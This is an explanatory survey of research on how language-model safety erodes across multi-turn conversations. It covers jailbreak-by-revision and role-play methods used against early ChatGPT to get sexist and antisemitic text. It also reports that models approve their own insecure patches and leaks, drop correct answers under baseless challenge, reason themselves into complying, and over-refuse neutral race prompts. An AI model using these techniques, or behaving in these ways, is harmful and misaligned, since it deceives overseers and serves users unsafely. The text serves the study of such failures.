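Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, even though no attempt is more likely to work than the one before. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each with the same wording. One automated judge counted half of the requests as successfully answered. Counting the conversations that went wrong at some point therefore cannot separate luck from the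 effect of conversation history. The failure rate at each turn is more informative, because it would stay flat if the attempts were independent.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured that rate in three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. The researchers numbered every message after the opening one, so "depth 11" is the assistant's sixth reply and "depth 101" its 51st.

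For the shorter conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, up to depth 11. This produced a tree of 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers built ten such trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so a complete tree of depth 101 was impossible, and for the longer conversations the researchers followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that an automated judge labelled safe.

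| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

If the retries had been independent, Gemma would have stayed at about 85% on the medical request, so the fall suggests that the earlier conversation affected the later replies. The fall began at around depth 3 or 4 and then slowed.

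History could have this effect in at least two ways. Each reply might be slightly more likely to be unsafe than the last, or a single unsafe reply might make the later ones unsafe. A rough calculation, not from the study, shows how hard it is to distinguish these using averages. Suppose Gemma has a constant 15% chance of giving its first unsafe medical reply at any turn, and that every reply after that is also unsafe. The share still safe at the sixth reply would be $0.85^6$, or 38%, which matches the table. But almost none would be safe by the 51st reply, whereas 15% were, so some conversations must have returned to safe replies or stayed safe for longer. A constant chance also can't explain the models whose first replies were all safe.

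The simulated user could also have become better at asking. To check this, Salmani and Lewis ran the safety classifier on the user's messages too, and found that they generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. After depth 30 to 40, the share of the user's messages classified as safe stayed near or above half for much of the remaining conversation. Increasingly blunt requests are therefore unlikely to have caused the decline. The researchers point out that increasingly subtle ones still could have, because a message that looks safe to a classifier can pursue a harmful aim indirectly. The study also does not separate the effects of the conversation's length, the user's earlier messages and the assistant's earlier replies, which all grew together.

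All of these figures depend on a single automated judge, Llama Guard 4. Salmani and Lewis caution that people or other judges might label partial refusals and medical information differently, and that a judge scoring the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly adversarial tone. A judge that became stricter as the conversation grew more hostile could produce part of the decline, though one that was equally strict at every turn would not. The choice of judge can change results greatly. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack succeeded in 96% of cases when they counted refusal phrases and in 2.7% when a language model scored the answers. The long-conversation study also used only two requests, so it shows that safe first replies did not guarantee safe later ones, but not how common such a decline is.

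### When an earlier refusal carries over

In other tests, a first refusal made the next one more likely. An early ChatGPT user described an informal example on an internet forum. When asked to compliment white people, the assistant declined, and then also declined to compliment black people. When asked about black people first, it complimented both groups. The user repeated the test several times with the same basic result, although the assistant was less consistent when one group was Asian people. Only the order of the two parallel questions changed, so the first reply seems to have shaped the second. This is only suggestive, because the user gave no counts and reversing the order changed the first question as well as the first reply.

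The reason an assistant gives for a refusal may determine which later questions it also refuses. Other early users found that ChatGPT would sometimes claim to be unable to name the first US president. In one conversation, it said that it could not answer historical questions, and then refused all the straightforward ones that followed. In another, its excuse applied only to the question asked, and it went on to name the sixteenth president and the second but still declined to name the first.

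*CHARM* (2026), a test of role play, shows a similar effect under more controlled conditions. It uses one question to check whether a model playing a character recognises the limits of that role, and another to check whether it keeps to them. GPT-4o declined much more often when it had already answered "No" to the first question in the same conversation than when the two questions came separately. The researchers did not count this as better role play, because the model may just have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

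*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks succeeded in 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal, down from 54.7%. That comparison is observational, and the model may have kept refusing those requests anyway. Jordan's own experiment controls for this by giving a model the same request with and without an earlier refusal.

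The study covered nine commercial models and 60 requests, each for one unfavourable opinion about a type of institution. In one condition, the model received the request on its own. In another, it first received an exaggerated version, which it usually refused. In a third, it first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. If the topic were cinema, the exaggerated version might ask for a ranking of every film, with a declaration that the ranking is objectively correct and that anyone who disagrees is a fool. The request itself would then ask which film the model would pick as the worst. The table shows how often four of the models gave the opinion.

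| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request | After answering a neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Three other Claude models also became more willing after a refusal, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. So an earlier refusal can have opposite effects even on models from the same company. An earlier answer to the neutral question lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of about 18 percentage points.

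Every model complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one. Refusing an unrelated request raised compliance in only two models and significantly lowered it in five.

Jordan's tentative explanation is that a model tends to keep to the position it took in its previous reply, so the outcome depends on what it refused. A model that has refused to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a personal choice without contradicting itself, whereas one that has refused to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set. This fits the results of a further test, which used refusals from public collections of test requests, where most requests asked for something usable such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than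 when asked directly. Jordan could not inspect the models' representations, so the explanation rests on their behaviour alone.

Changing what a request asked for had a much larger effect than any earlier refusal. In Jordan's experiment, 265 refused requests for usable material were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every try, without any earlier conversation. The rewriting was meant to leave out the withheld material, so the explanations did not necessarily contain it. For the cinema, Jordan's account predicts that the wording of the first refusal matters. An assistant that says it cannot give scores can criticise the summary without contradicting itself, but one that says it cannot give any opinion of the film cannot.

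## How models judge text they have written themselves

When a customer asks a cinema's assistant what is wrong with a summary it wrote, the assistant has to judge its own writing. Models tend to rate work they have just produced too highly, but they will also give up a correct answer because a user doubts it. Even so, they criticise their own work well enough that developers have built a training method on it.

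### Self-criticism as a training method

The method comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily answered harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, the "constitution" of the title, and put the model through a loop:

1. The model answers a request designed to draw out harmful content.
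2. A ready-made instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer.
3. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. The rewritten answer replaces the original, and the loop starts again with a new principle.

The researchers repeated the loop four times for each of 182,831 requests. They then trained a new model on the rewritten answers, so that it would give similar answers straight away, and on helpful answers to ordinary questions. In a later stage, a model chose the less harmful reply from each pair it was given, and those choices replaced human judgements of harm in reinforcement learning.

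The critiques were often inaccurate. In one example, the model first gave advice on shoplifting, then rewrote its answer to discourage theft and suggest food banks. In a later critique, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The first revision still removed most of the harmful content in nearly every case, and later ones changed little. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. So in large models, the instruction to revise seems to account for most of the improvement, and a good revision is weak evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the original.

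The loop makes answers safer only because the model is instructed to make them safer. A model that can find and remove harmful content can presumably also find and remove caution. Bai and colleagues expect the method could change a model's tone or personality, and they warn of its "dual use", because a developer could train a harmful system in the same way. In a conversation, the user writes the instructions, so a customer who asks for a less bland summary, and then an even less bland one, is repeating the researchers' procedure with a different principle.

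The comparison is limited because the model in the loop had no refusal training and would have followed instructions to make an answer either safer or less safe. A finished assistant has learned to prefer the safer answer, but its training examples place that answer directly after the original request and leave out the critique and the instruction to revise. The assistant therefore learns to give a safe first answer but gets little practice at refusing to make one less safe. If refusal training covers only requests that resemble its examples, as the experiments on over-refusal suggest, the assistant might comply when asked to make a safe answer less safe, though Bai and colleagues did not test this.

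They also wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's previous assistant, which could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. The people grading its replies had rewarded evasion. The new model explained its objections instead. This is more useful to an honest user, but it also gives a dishonest one much more text to criticise or revise than "I can't answer that" does.

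### Judging the same work in a fresh context

The critique instruction in Constitutional AI stated that the model's answer contained something harmful, which may be why the critiques tended to be too harsh. When the question is neutral, models tend to judge their own work more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate work for correctness or risk, and compared the ratings when the same work appeared in different places.

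In the fresh-context format, the user asked the model to assess the work in a new conversation that left out the exchange that produced it. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared as the assistant's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias here if it rates the work more favourably in the assistant's turn than in a fresh context. The researchers say they tested ten models for this bias, but the paper names eleven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

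Their clearest test used programming, because they could check the ratings against the facts. They chose reported problems in real software that a weaker model had failed to fix, and had each model write a patch (a code change meant to fix the problem). They then ran the software's own tests to see whether the patch worked.

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, the researchers used a statistic called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the meaning is simple. Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the working one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

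$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_w > r_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_w = r_b),$$

where $r_w$ is the rating of the working patch and $r_b$ that of the broken one. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 7, and two broken ones 5 and 3. The working patch has the higher rating in all six pairs of a working and a broken patch, so the AUROC is 1. If the model raises its rating of one broken patch from 5 to 8, that patch is now rated below the 9, level with the 8 and above the 7. Counting the tie as half, the working patch is rated higher in 4.5 of the 6 pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Adding one point to every patch would have left the AUROC at 1, because the order would not have changed.

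When GPT-5 rated patches it had written, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If each working patch is paired with each broken one, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1% in a fresh context to 8% and 11% in the other two formats. General optimism could not have caused this, since raising every rating equally would not change their order. GPT-5 inflated its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones.

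The models were also more lenient about the safety of their own work. The researchers planted comments in the code that steered models into writing security flaws, kept the patches that contained one, and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made approval of such a patch five times more likely. Another test simulated an office in which the assistant could forward confidential e-mails. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Ratings swung the other way five to ten times less often. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason brought no consistent improvement.

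### What sets off the leniency

Telling a model that it wrote something had very little effect. In a fresh context, a model's average risk ratings for insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of one another, whether it was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it.

When a model rated another model's patch in the assistant's turn, as if it had written the patch itself, its leniency mostly shrank or disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats that had made GPT-5's own ratings less accurate, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model really had just written the text presented as its own. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own work, but leave the mechanism to future research.

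Results were less consistent for other kinds of text. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, presenting the essays as their own made the average rating more lenient in only three of ten models. Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.4 points out of 10. In 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, half of them involving scam e-mails, ratings did become more lenient, even though the models had not chosen the actions. Real authorship therefore strengthens the effect but is not always necessary.

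Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing the assistant's labels barely changed harm readings in Llama 3. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Khullar's team, because the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel's team relabelled the conversation before an answer and read the model's representations, without asking the model for an opinion. Khullar's team moved the work being judged into a new conversation and asked for a rating. A model's representations of a text could show equal harm in both places even if its ratings differed, much as they can show harm when the model doesn't refuse. The results also partly agree, because in the programming tests an assistant label on somebody else's patch usually had little effect.

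Self-referential framing normally concerns text that the assistant really has just written, which is where the leniency was strongest. This hardly matters for a neutral film summary, which contains nothing to overlook, but it could matter after a revision or two. Once the assistant has written a version that contains some opinion, it may judge that version more acceptable than the same words from a stranger, and go a little further when the customer asks again. This is an extrapolation, since Khullar and colleagues did not ask for revisions or measure refusals, and they acknowledge that they did not study realistic multi-turn conversations.

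### Giving way when challenged

Users who want a revision seldom ask for a neutral rating first. They may instead object, as in "Your summary is too kind", and models often accept even baseless objections.

An early demonstration, from spring 2023, is Wang, Yue and Sun's *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* They collected questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy play a user who believed a wrong answer. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly answered that four people sharing seven pizzas, each cut into eight slices, get 14 slices each. The simulated user replied that seven pizzas make 14 slices in total, so each person gets four. Both steps are wrong, but ChatGPT agreed and apologised for its supposed mistake.

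The researchers ran each debate twice, once with ChatGPT's answer first and once with the user's, and counted a failure if ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in either. It failed on 42% of the school mathematics problems, 79% of the logic problems, and an average of 33% of the questions across three commonsense sets. In mathematics, ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer 36% of the time when its own answer came first and 12% when the user's did. In logic, the figures were 38% and 63%.

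Uncertainty explains only a little of this. The researchers had ChatGPT solve each mathematics problem nine more times, and even when all nine attempts were correct, it failed in 35% of cases. They also asked it, outside the debate, whether the user's solution was right. When ChatGPT had called that solution wrong, it still failed 37% of the time, so it evidently sometimes accepted arguments in a debate that it could reject outside one.

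Wang and colleagues suspect that training taught ChatGPT to apologise. When a person corrects a model's mistake, the desired reply is to admit it. A model that cannot identify why it was wrong may learn to admit fault whenever a conversation looks like a correction. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so this is a guess, though the template-like apologies in the conversations fit it. In a sample of 30 failures in mathematics, ChatGPT simply conceded in half. In most of the others, it argued over minor points and missed the main error.

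More recent work also counts the cases in which giving way is useful. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee also varied how much a model could write before giving its final answer. The table shows results for three of the models on questions from a broad knowledge test.

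| Model | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When given room to reason, the two Qwen models corrected far more wrong answers. The share of right answers they abandoned rose in one model and barely changed in the other. The gains for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance.

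Whether an objection helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers the model corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. In its longer replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which added $0.34 \times 0.432$, or 14.7 points, and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, which removed $0.66 \times 0.136$, or 9.0 points. Its accuracy therefore rose by 5.7 points. If $c$ is the share of wrong answers corrected and $k$ is the share of right answers abandoned, gains and losses cancel at a starting accuracy of $a = c/(c+k)$, about 76% here. Above that level, the same rates would have lowered the model's accuracy.

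Other work is less encouraging. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", with an average accuracy drop of 17%. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges led models to drop correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. That work concerned short factual answers, which may explain why its results differ from Lee's. Working through a problem again can help a model find a mistake, but it can't supply a fact, such as a date, that the model never learned.

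Models sometimes concede politely without changing their answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as an apology, but abandoned only a fifth of its right answers. If the cinema's assistant replies "you're right, my summary was too kind", a tester would have to check whether the new version describes the film any differently.

Lee's experiments suggest that training this tendency away could also make a model correct fewer of its mistakes. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's representations and had it answer without reasoning, it no longer abandoned any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect in either direction.

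The same model can be lenient towards its own work and quick to abandon it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 was reluctant to change an answer it could see, yet gave opposing advice too much weight. They found the same reluctance in GPT-4o and o1-preview. The wording of the request probably affects which tendency is stronger. A user who asks "how good is your summary?" leaves the verdict to the assistant, which can then be lenient, whereas a user who objects has already given a verdict, and the easiest reply is to agree and revise.

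All of these experiments tested whether the model would keep a factual answer under pressure. Safety training reinforces refusals but not arithmetic answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant would abandon a refusal under the same pressure. They do make it plausible that an assistant asked to fix a "too cautious" answer would accept the complaint without checking whether the caution was right.

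### A model's own reasoning as earlier output

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning becomes part of the context for the reply, so a model's own earlier output can influence its answer within a single turn, before the user has asked for any critique.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models that recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way to answering it, even when the user has not tried to trick them. The models often invent a respectable purpose for the request. For example, a model asked for help with a theft may suppose that the user is a security professional testing defences. Other models decide that the question is hypothetical, or speculate about legal exceptions. In the film example, the assistant might note that the cinema forbids opinions, suppose that the customer is a student writing an essay on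 reviewing, though the customer never mentioned one, and then give its opinion of the film.

Yong and Bach tested open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, including the s1.1 series, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron and smaller models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each began as a model that already refused harmful requests, which developers then trained further on subjects such as mathematics, science or code. The researchers sent the models 313 plainly harmful requests. A judge model scored each final answer for harm from 1 to 5, with a strict threshold of 2 for an unsafe answer. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

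Here too, the models could still recognise harm even when they did not refuse. When asked directly, the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly noted in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal before excusing it.

The excuses models make in their reasoning explain only part of the rise in unsafe answers. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to identify these excuses, after checking its labels against their own on 250 examples. Between 20% and 60% of unsafe answers, depending on the model, followed reasoning that contained at least one excuse. Since at least 40% of each model's unsafe answers followed reasoning without one, the reasoning training must also have weakened refusal in some other way.

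Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes a model more inclined to comply, and that its excuses then make the model perceive the request as less harmful. They tested this mainly on s1.1-7B, using two directions in its representations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. On the harmful requests, the model's representations pointed strongly away from compliance before reasoning training and towards it afterwards.

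To isolate the effect of the excuses, the researchers took 102 hand-labelled examples. Whenever the model wrote an excusing sentence, they stopped it and had it rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. On their scale, the original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. In a further test, the researchers strengthened the harm signal just after an excuse, and the model went back to refusing more often. Both results indicate that the excuses help produce the unsafe answers, at least in this model.

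In the experiments on harm and refusal as separate signals, a user's persuasive rewording could make a harmful request register as harmless. Here the model supplies the persuasion itself. Self-referential framing might make that easier because the stated task already has a respectable purpose, getting feedback on a text, so the model would not need to invent one. Yong and Bach used only direct requests, so they did not test this.

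More reasoning does not reliably make models safer. It helped Lee's models correct their answers but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4's leniency. Yong and Bach cite work in which reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers prevented them from thinking. The effect probably depends largely on what the reasoning training included. The s1.1 models learned from 1,000 science and puzzle examples, with nothing about when to refuse. These examples contained none of the usual excusing phrases, such as "maybe the user", so the models did not copy the habit from them.

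When Yong and Bach added 50 worked examples of reasoning about safety to those 1,000 examples and trained the 7-billion-parameter model again, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse for complying, but the model had become less inclined to comply and refused anyway.

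## Why the method failed on racism in some tests

In ChatGPT's first months, one writer asked it for antisemitic verse and was surprised at how firmly it refused, while another got a racist article from it within nine days of ChatGPT's release. The idea that self-referential prompting fails on racism rests on informal tests like these. No published experiment appears to have compared the results of asking models to criticise their own answers about racism with the results for another subject.

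### What the testers tried

*It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023), written for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives the most detailed account. In December 2022, Wittes asked ChatGPT for antisemitic poems. It told him repeatedly that antisemitism was wrong and that it would not stereotype people. At most, it wrote a poem whose main character fitted an antisemitic caricature, without drawing any conclusion from this.

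Gaumond then tried to get sexist lyrics through repeated revision. She asked for a song with a title that patronised women, and ChatGPT wrote verses about a woman who overcomes prejudice. She kept asking for changes that made things worse for the woman, and the seventh prompt produced a mildly sexist version, though it still ended on an encouraging note. The next morning the same approach failed. She asked three times for a bleaker ending, but the last verse stayed uplifting each time. She suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model overnight.

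Up to this point, ChatGPT had given in on sexism and kept refusing on antisemitism. But Wittes had mostly asked directly, while Gaumond had asked for revisions, so the method changed along with the subject.

About a month later, Gaumond also used revision successfully on antisemitism. ChatGPT refused her direct request for a speech by a Nazi leader, but after a roundabout series of factual questions it quoted part of a real speech, then turned that answer into a dramatic scene at her request. In another test, she began with neutral questions about wartime events that didn't mention the Holocaust, so that ChatGPT would bring it up on its own. She then asked for a song about the events and had ChatGPT rework the material in one style after another. One of the last versions was so offensive that she and Wittes declined to print it in full. In these tests, requests to rework earlier output eventually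 produced worse material on antisemitism than on sexism.

*ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem* (Vock, 2022), published in the New Statesman, describes a similar contrast between direct and indirect requests. ChatGPT declined to write a racist story, but when Vock asked it to write in the voice of an invented author with racist views, it produced a detailed racist article. It did the same for several other bigoted characters. These requests used role play and did not refer to anything ChatGPT had already written, so they are not evidence about critique or revision. They do show that in December 2022 there was at least one easy way to get around ChatGPT's refusal to write racist content.

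### How little a few refusals prove

Neither article gives success rates, and a handful of attempts can be very misleading. Suppose a method works with probability $p$ on each independent try. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If someone tries the method three times on racism and gets three refusals, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. Those results therefore cannot rule out that the method works more than half the time.

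| Tries, all refused | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Gaumond would have recorded a failure on sexism if she had stopped after six prompts. But her seven prompts were not independent tries, because each asked for changes to the previous draft. Counting each conversation as one try makes more sense, and gives one success on the first day and one failure the next morning. An overnight change to the model or luck could explain the difference.

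Comparing two subjects takes even more data. Suppose a method works in all three tries on sexism and in none of three on racism. If the subjects were equally difficult, the three successes would be equally likely to fall in any of 20 combinations of the six tries. Only one combination puts all three on sexism, so the chance of that split is 1 in 20. With two successes on sexism and none on racism, it is 1 in 5. A tester would need about 60 tries on each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 10% and 30%.

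### Four possible explanations

If requests for critique really do fail more often on racism, several explanations are possible. The developer may have trained the model more heavily to refuse on this subject. A critique of an anti-racist answer may itself be racist, so requesting one is almost as explicit as requesting the withheld content directly. The model's earlier statements against racism may make it more likely to keep to that position. Or the model may comply, and an output classifier may then block the response.

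A tester could separate these explanations by changing the text under criticism and by checking where the failure occurs.

| Explanation | Same anti-racist text, credited to a stranger | Neutral text about race, written by the assistant | Where the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier refusal training | Still refuses | May refuse this too | In the assistant's reply |
| The critique would be racist | Refuses, or criticises only the style | Answers | In the assistant's reply |
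| The earlier answer holds it to a position | Refuses less | Refuses less | In the assistant's reply |
| An output classifier | Blocks a racist critique | Lets a harmless critique through | After the reply, as a block or warning |

More than one of these could be true at once, and nobody seems to have run the comparison.

### Heavier training on racism

Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, an article in Fortune, describes guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour that OpenAI dated July 2022, updated that December and made public in February 2023. ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on a protected characteristic" and, on a touchy subject such as racism, to offer the viewpoints of others and avoid judging a group as good or bad.

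This rule is strict, but lists of protected characteristics normally include sex as well as race and religion, so it doesn't explain why ChatGPT would write sexist verse more readily than antisemitic verse. If training caused the difference, the cause must have been the number of examples on each subject or how strictly people graded them, and OpenAI has not published either.

Outsiders had the impression that preventing racist output was a priority for OpenAI. The Astral Codex Ten post on ChatGPT's launch said that OpenAI had put a lot of effort into stopping journalists from tricking the model into racist statements. A commentary republished by Communications of the ACM in early 2023 observed that ChatGPT rarely said anything overtly racist, unlike Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 a day after releasing it. But both impressions were based on ChatGPT's behaviour, which is what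 needs explaining.

The guidelines also barred ChatGPT from arguing for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice when a user asked about them, but allowed it to describe the arguments of historical people and movements. Gaumond's dramatised speech took roughly that form, as did some of the texts Vock obtained. A model trained on this distinction could plausibly refuse a direct request for hateful material but write the same material for a historical character.

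Heavier training should also cause over-refusal, as in the invented calculation earlier, where extra training raised refusals of everything on a topic. Gaumond found something like this in December 2022, when she asked ChatGPT for a story about a German train driver in 1942 and then asked who his passengers were. It listed troops, supplies and possibly civilians. She asked for others and then gave a heavy hint, but it never mentioned the deportation of Jews. Her follow-up questions were about its own earlier answer, so the self-referential framing failed here, although she wanted a historical fact. When she tried again a month later, ChatGPT mentioned the deportations without a hint.

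Over-refusal on race still occurs. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 requests built from neutral sentence templates in English and none in Swahili. About 104 of the refusals (61.5%) involved race and ethnicity. Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language. The paper infers that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English wording rather than its meaning, probably because developers do most of their safety training in English. This could not be checked without inspecting the model, which was not possible in the study.

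This result supports the training explanation in one respect, since it fits the idea that a developer trained hard on race. It also weakens that explanation, because if the training tied refusal to certain English words, a request without them, such as "what is wrong with your answer?", might not trigger a refusal. The words would still be in the context, in the first request and the first answer, so the outcome depends largely on how much weight the model gives to earlier turns.

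Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can also increase its refusals on others, which makes a gap between racism and sexism harder to explain. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) altered the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to make it refuse more on one chosen topic. The version altered for hate speech refused 94.0% of hateful requests, up from 78.0%. Although the change was meant to be selective, this version also refused 85.0% of requests about crime, up from 63.9%, and 60.0% of requests for health advice, up from 10.0%. If ordinary training has a similar effect, a model trained to refuse racist requests should also refuse more sexist ones.

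### When the critique would itself be racist

When an assistant critiques its own neutral film summary, even a mild criticism can reveal an opinion. But its first answer to a racist request is rarely neutral. It tends to say that racism is wrong and that people deserve equal respect, as ChatGPT told Wittes about antisemitism. The assistant can't dispute the main point of that answer without defending racism, so asking for a critique is close to repeating the direct request.

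The three forms of self-referential framing should then give different results. Asking for a reply from somebody who disagrees should fail most often, because the reply would have to be racist. A request for a critique can be met harmlessly, because the assistant can say that its answer was preachy, repetitive or short of evidence without disputing its conclusion. A request for a revision is the easiest to meet harmlessly, since an answer can become shorter or less solemn and still oppose racism. On this account, many failures on racism would not look like refusals, because the assistant would still write a critique, though not the kind the user wanted.

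ChatGPT took that option with Gaumond's first song, keeping the patronising title but writing verses against the attitude behind it. Joad and colleagues also offer some indirect support. In one of their tests, a language model rewrote requests to draw a different kind of refusal on the same topic, such as a complaint that the question was incomplete. This worked better for some kinds of refusal than others. They suggest this may be because a model that recognises a request as harmful keeps giving a safety refusal however the request is phrased. But they were seeking other kinds of refusal, not compliance, and they used single messages, so the result applies only loosely to a critique.

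This explanation applies to almost any prejudice, since a critique disputing an anti-sexist answer would be sexist too. It explains why the method worked on sexism first only if we add that mild sexism was available as an intermediate step. Gaumond asked ChatGPT for a sadder story about one woman, never for an argument against women's equality, and the sexism built up from the details. A similar series of requests about one member of an ethnic group might also have worked, or might not, and Wittes's brief attempt at a caricature is too little evidence to tell.

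### When an earlier answer holds the model to a position

Jordan suggested that a model tends to keep to the position in its previous reply. If that reply called racism morally wrong, defending racism in the next message would contradict it, whatever form the request took.

Most refusals by recent models contain a moral objection. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 200 replies from each of several models to requests they might refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 declined in 85.5% of cases and gave an ethical reason in 91.8% of those refusals. GPT-5.3 declined in 87.5% of cases and gave an ethical reason in 86.9% of its refusals. Bare refusals, which contain less that a user could hold the model to, made up 4.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals and 9.1% of GPT-5.3's.

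The end of Gaumond's longest conversation fits this account well. ChatGPT added a note below the most offensive version of the story that such treatment of the Holocaust was inappropriate, then refused her next request for a revision. When she asked for the previous story back, it returned an earlier, harmless version. It refused to rewrite that version in a style it had used a few minutes before, and when she pointed this out, it apologised for having used the style. The requests had hardly changed, but the context now contained several statements by ChatGPT that they were wrong. The last requests may also have been openly objectionable enough for ChatGPT to refuse them on their own, but nobody tried them in a fresh context.

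Her first song counts against this explanation. ChatGPT had written several sets of verses in praise of women, but it still produced a sexist version on the seventh prompt. Verses may constrain a model less than a stated objection does, since a songwriter can write from more than one point of view. The explanation would again account for a special resistance to racism only if models state objections to racism more often or more firmly than objections to sexism, and the figures on ethical reasons are not broken down that way.

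### A filter on the output

ChatGPT had some kind of filter at the time. After it wrote the Nazi leader's scene, the black text turned bright orange and a message appeared at the bottom of the page. The model only generates text, so a separate system presumably changed the colour. Gaumond and Wittes say it is unclear what part, if any, human moderators played in cases like this.

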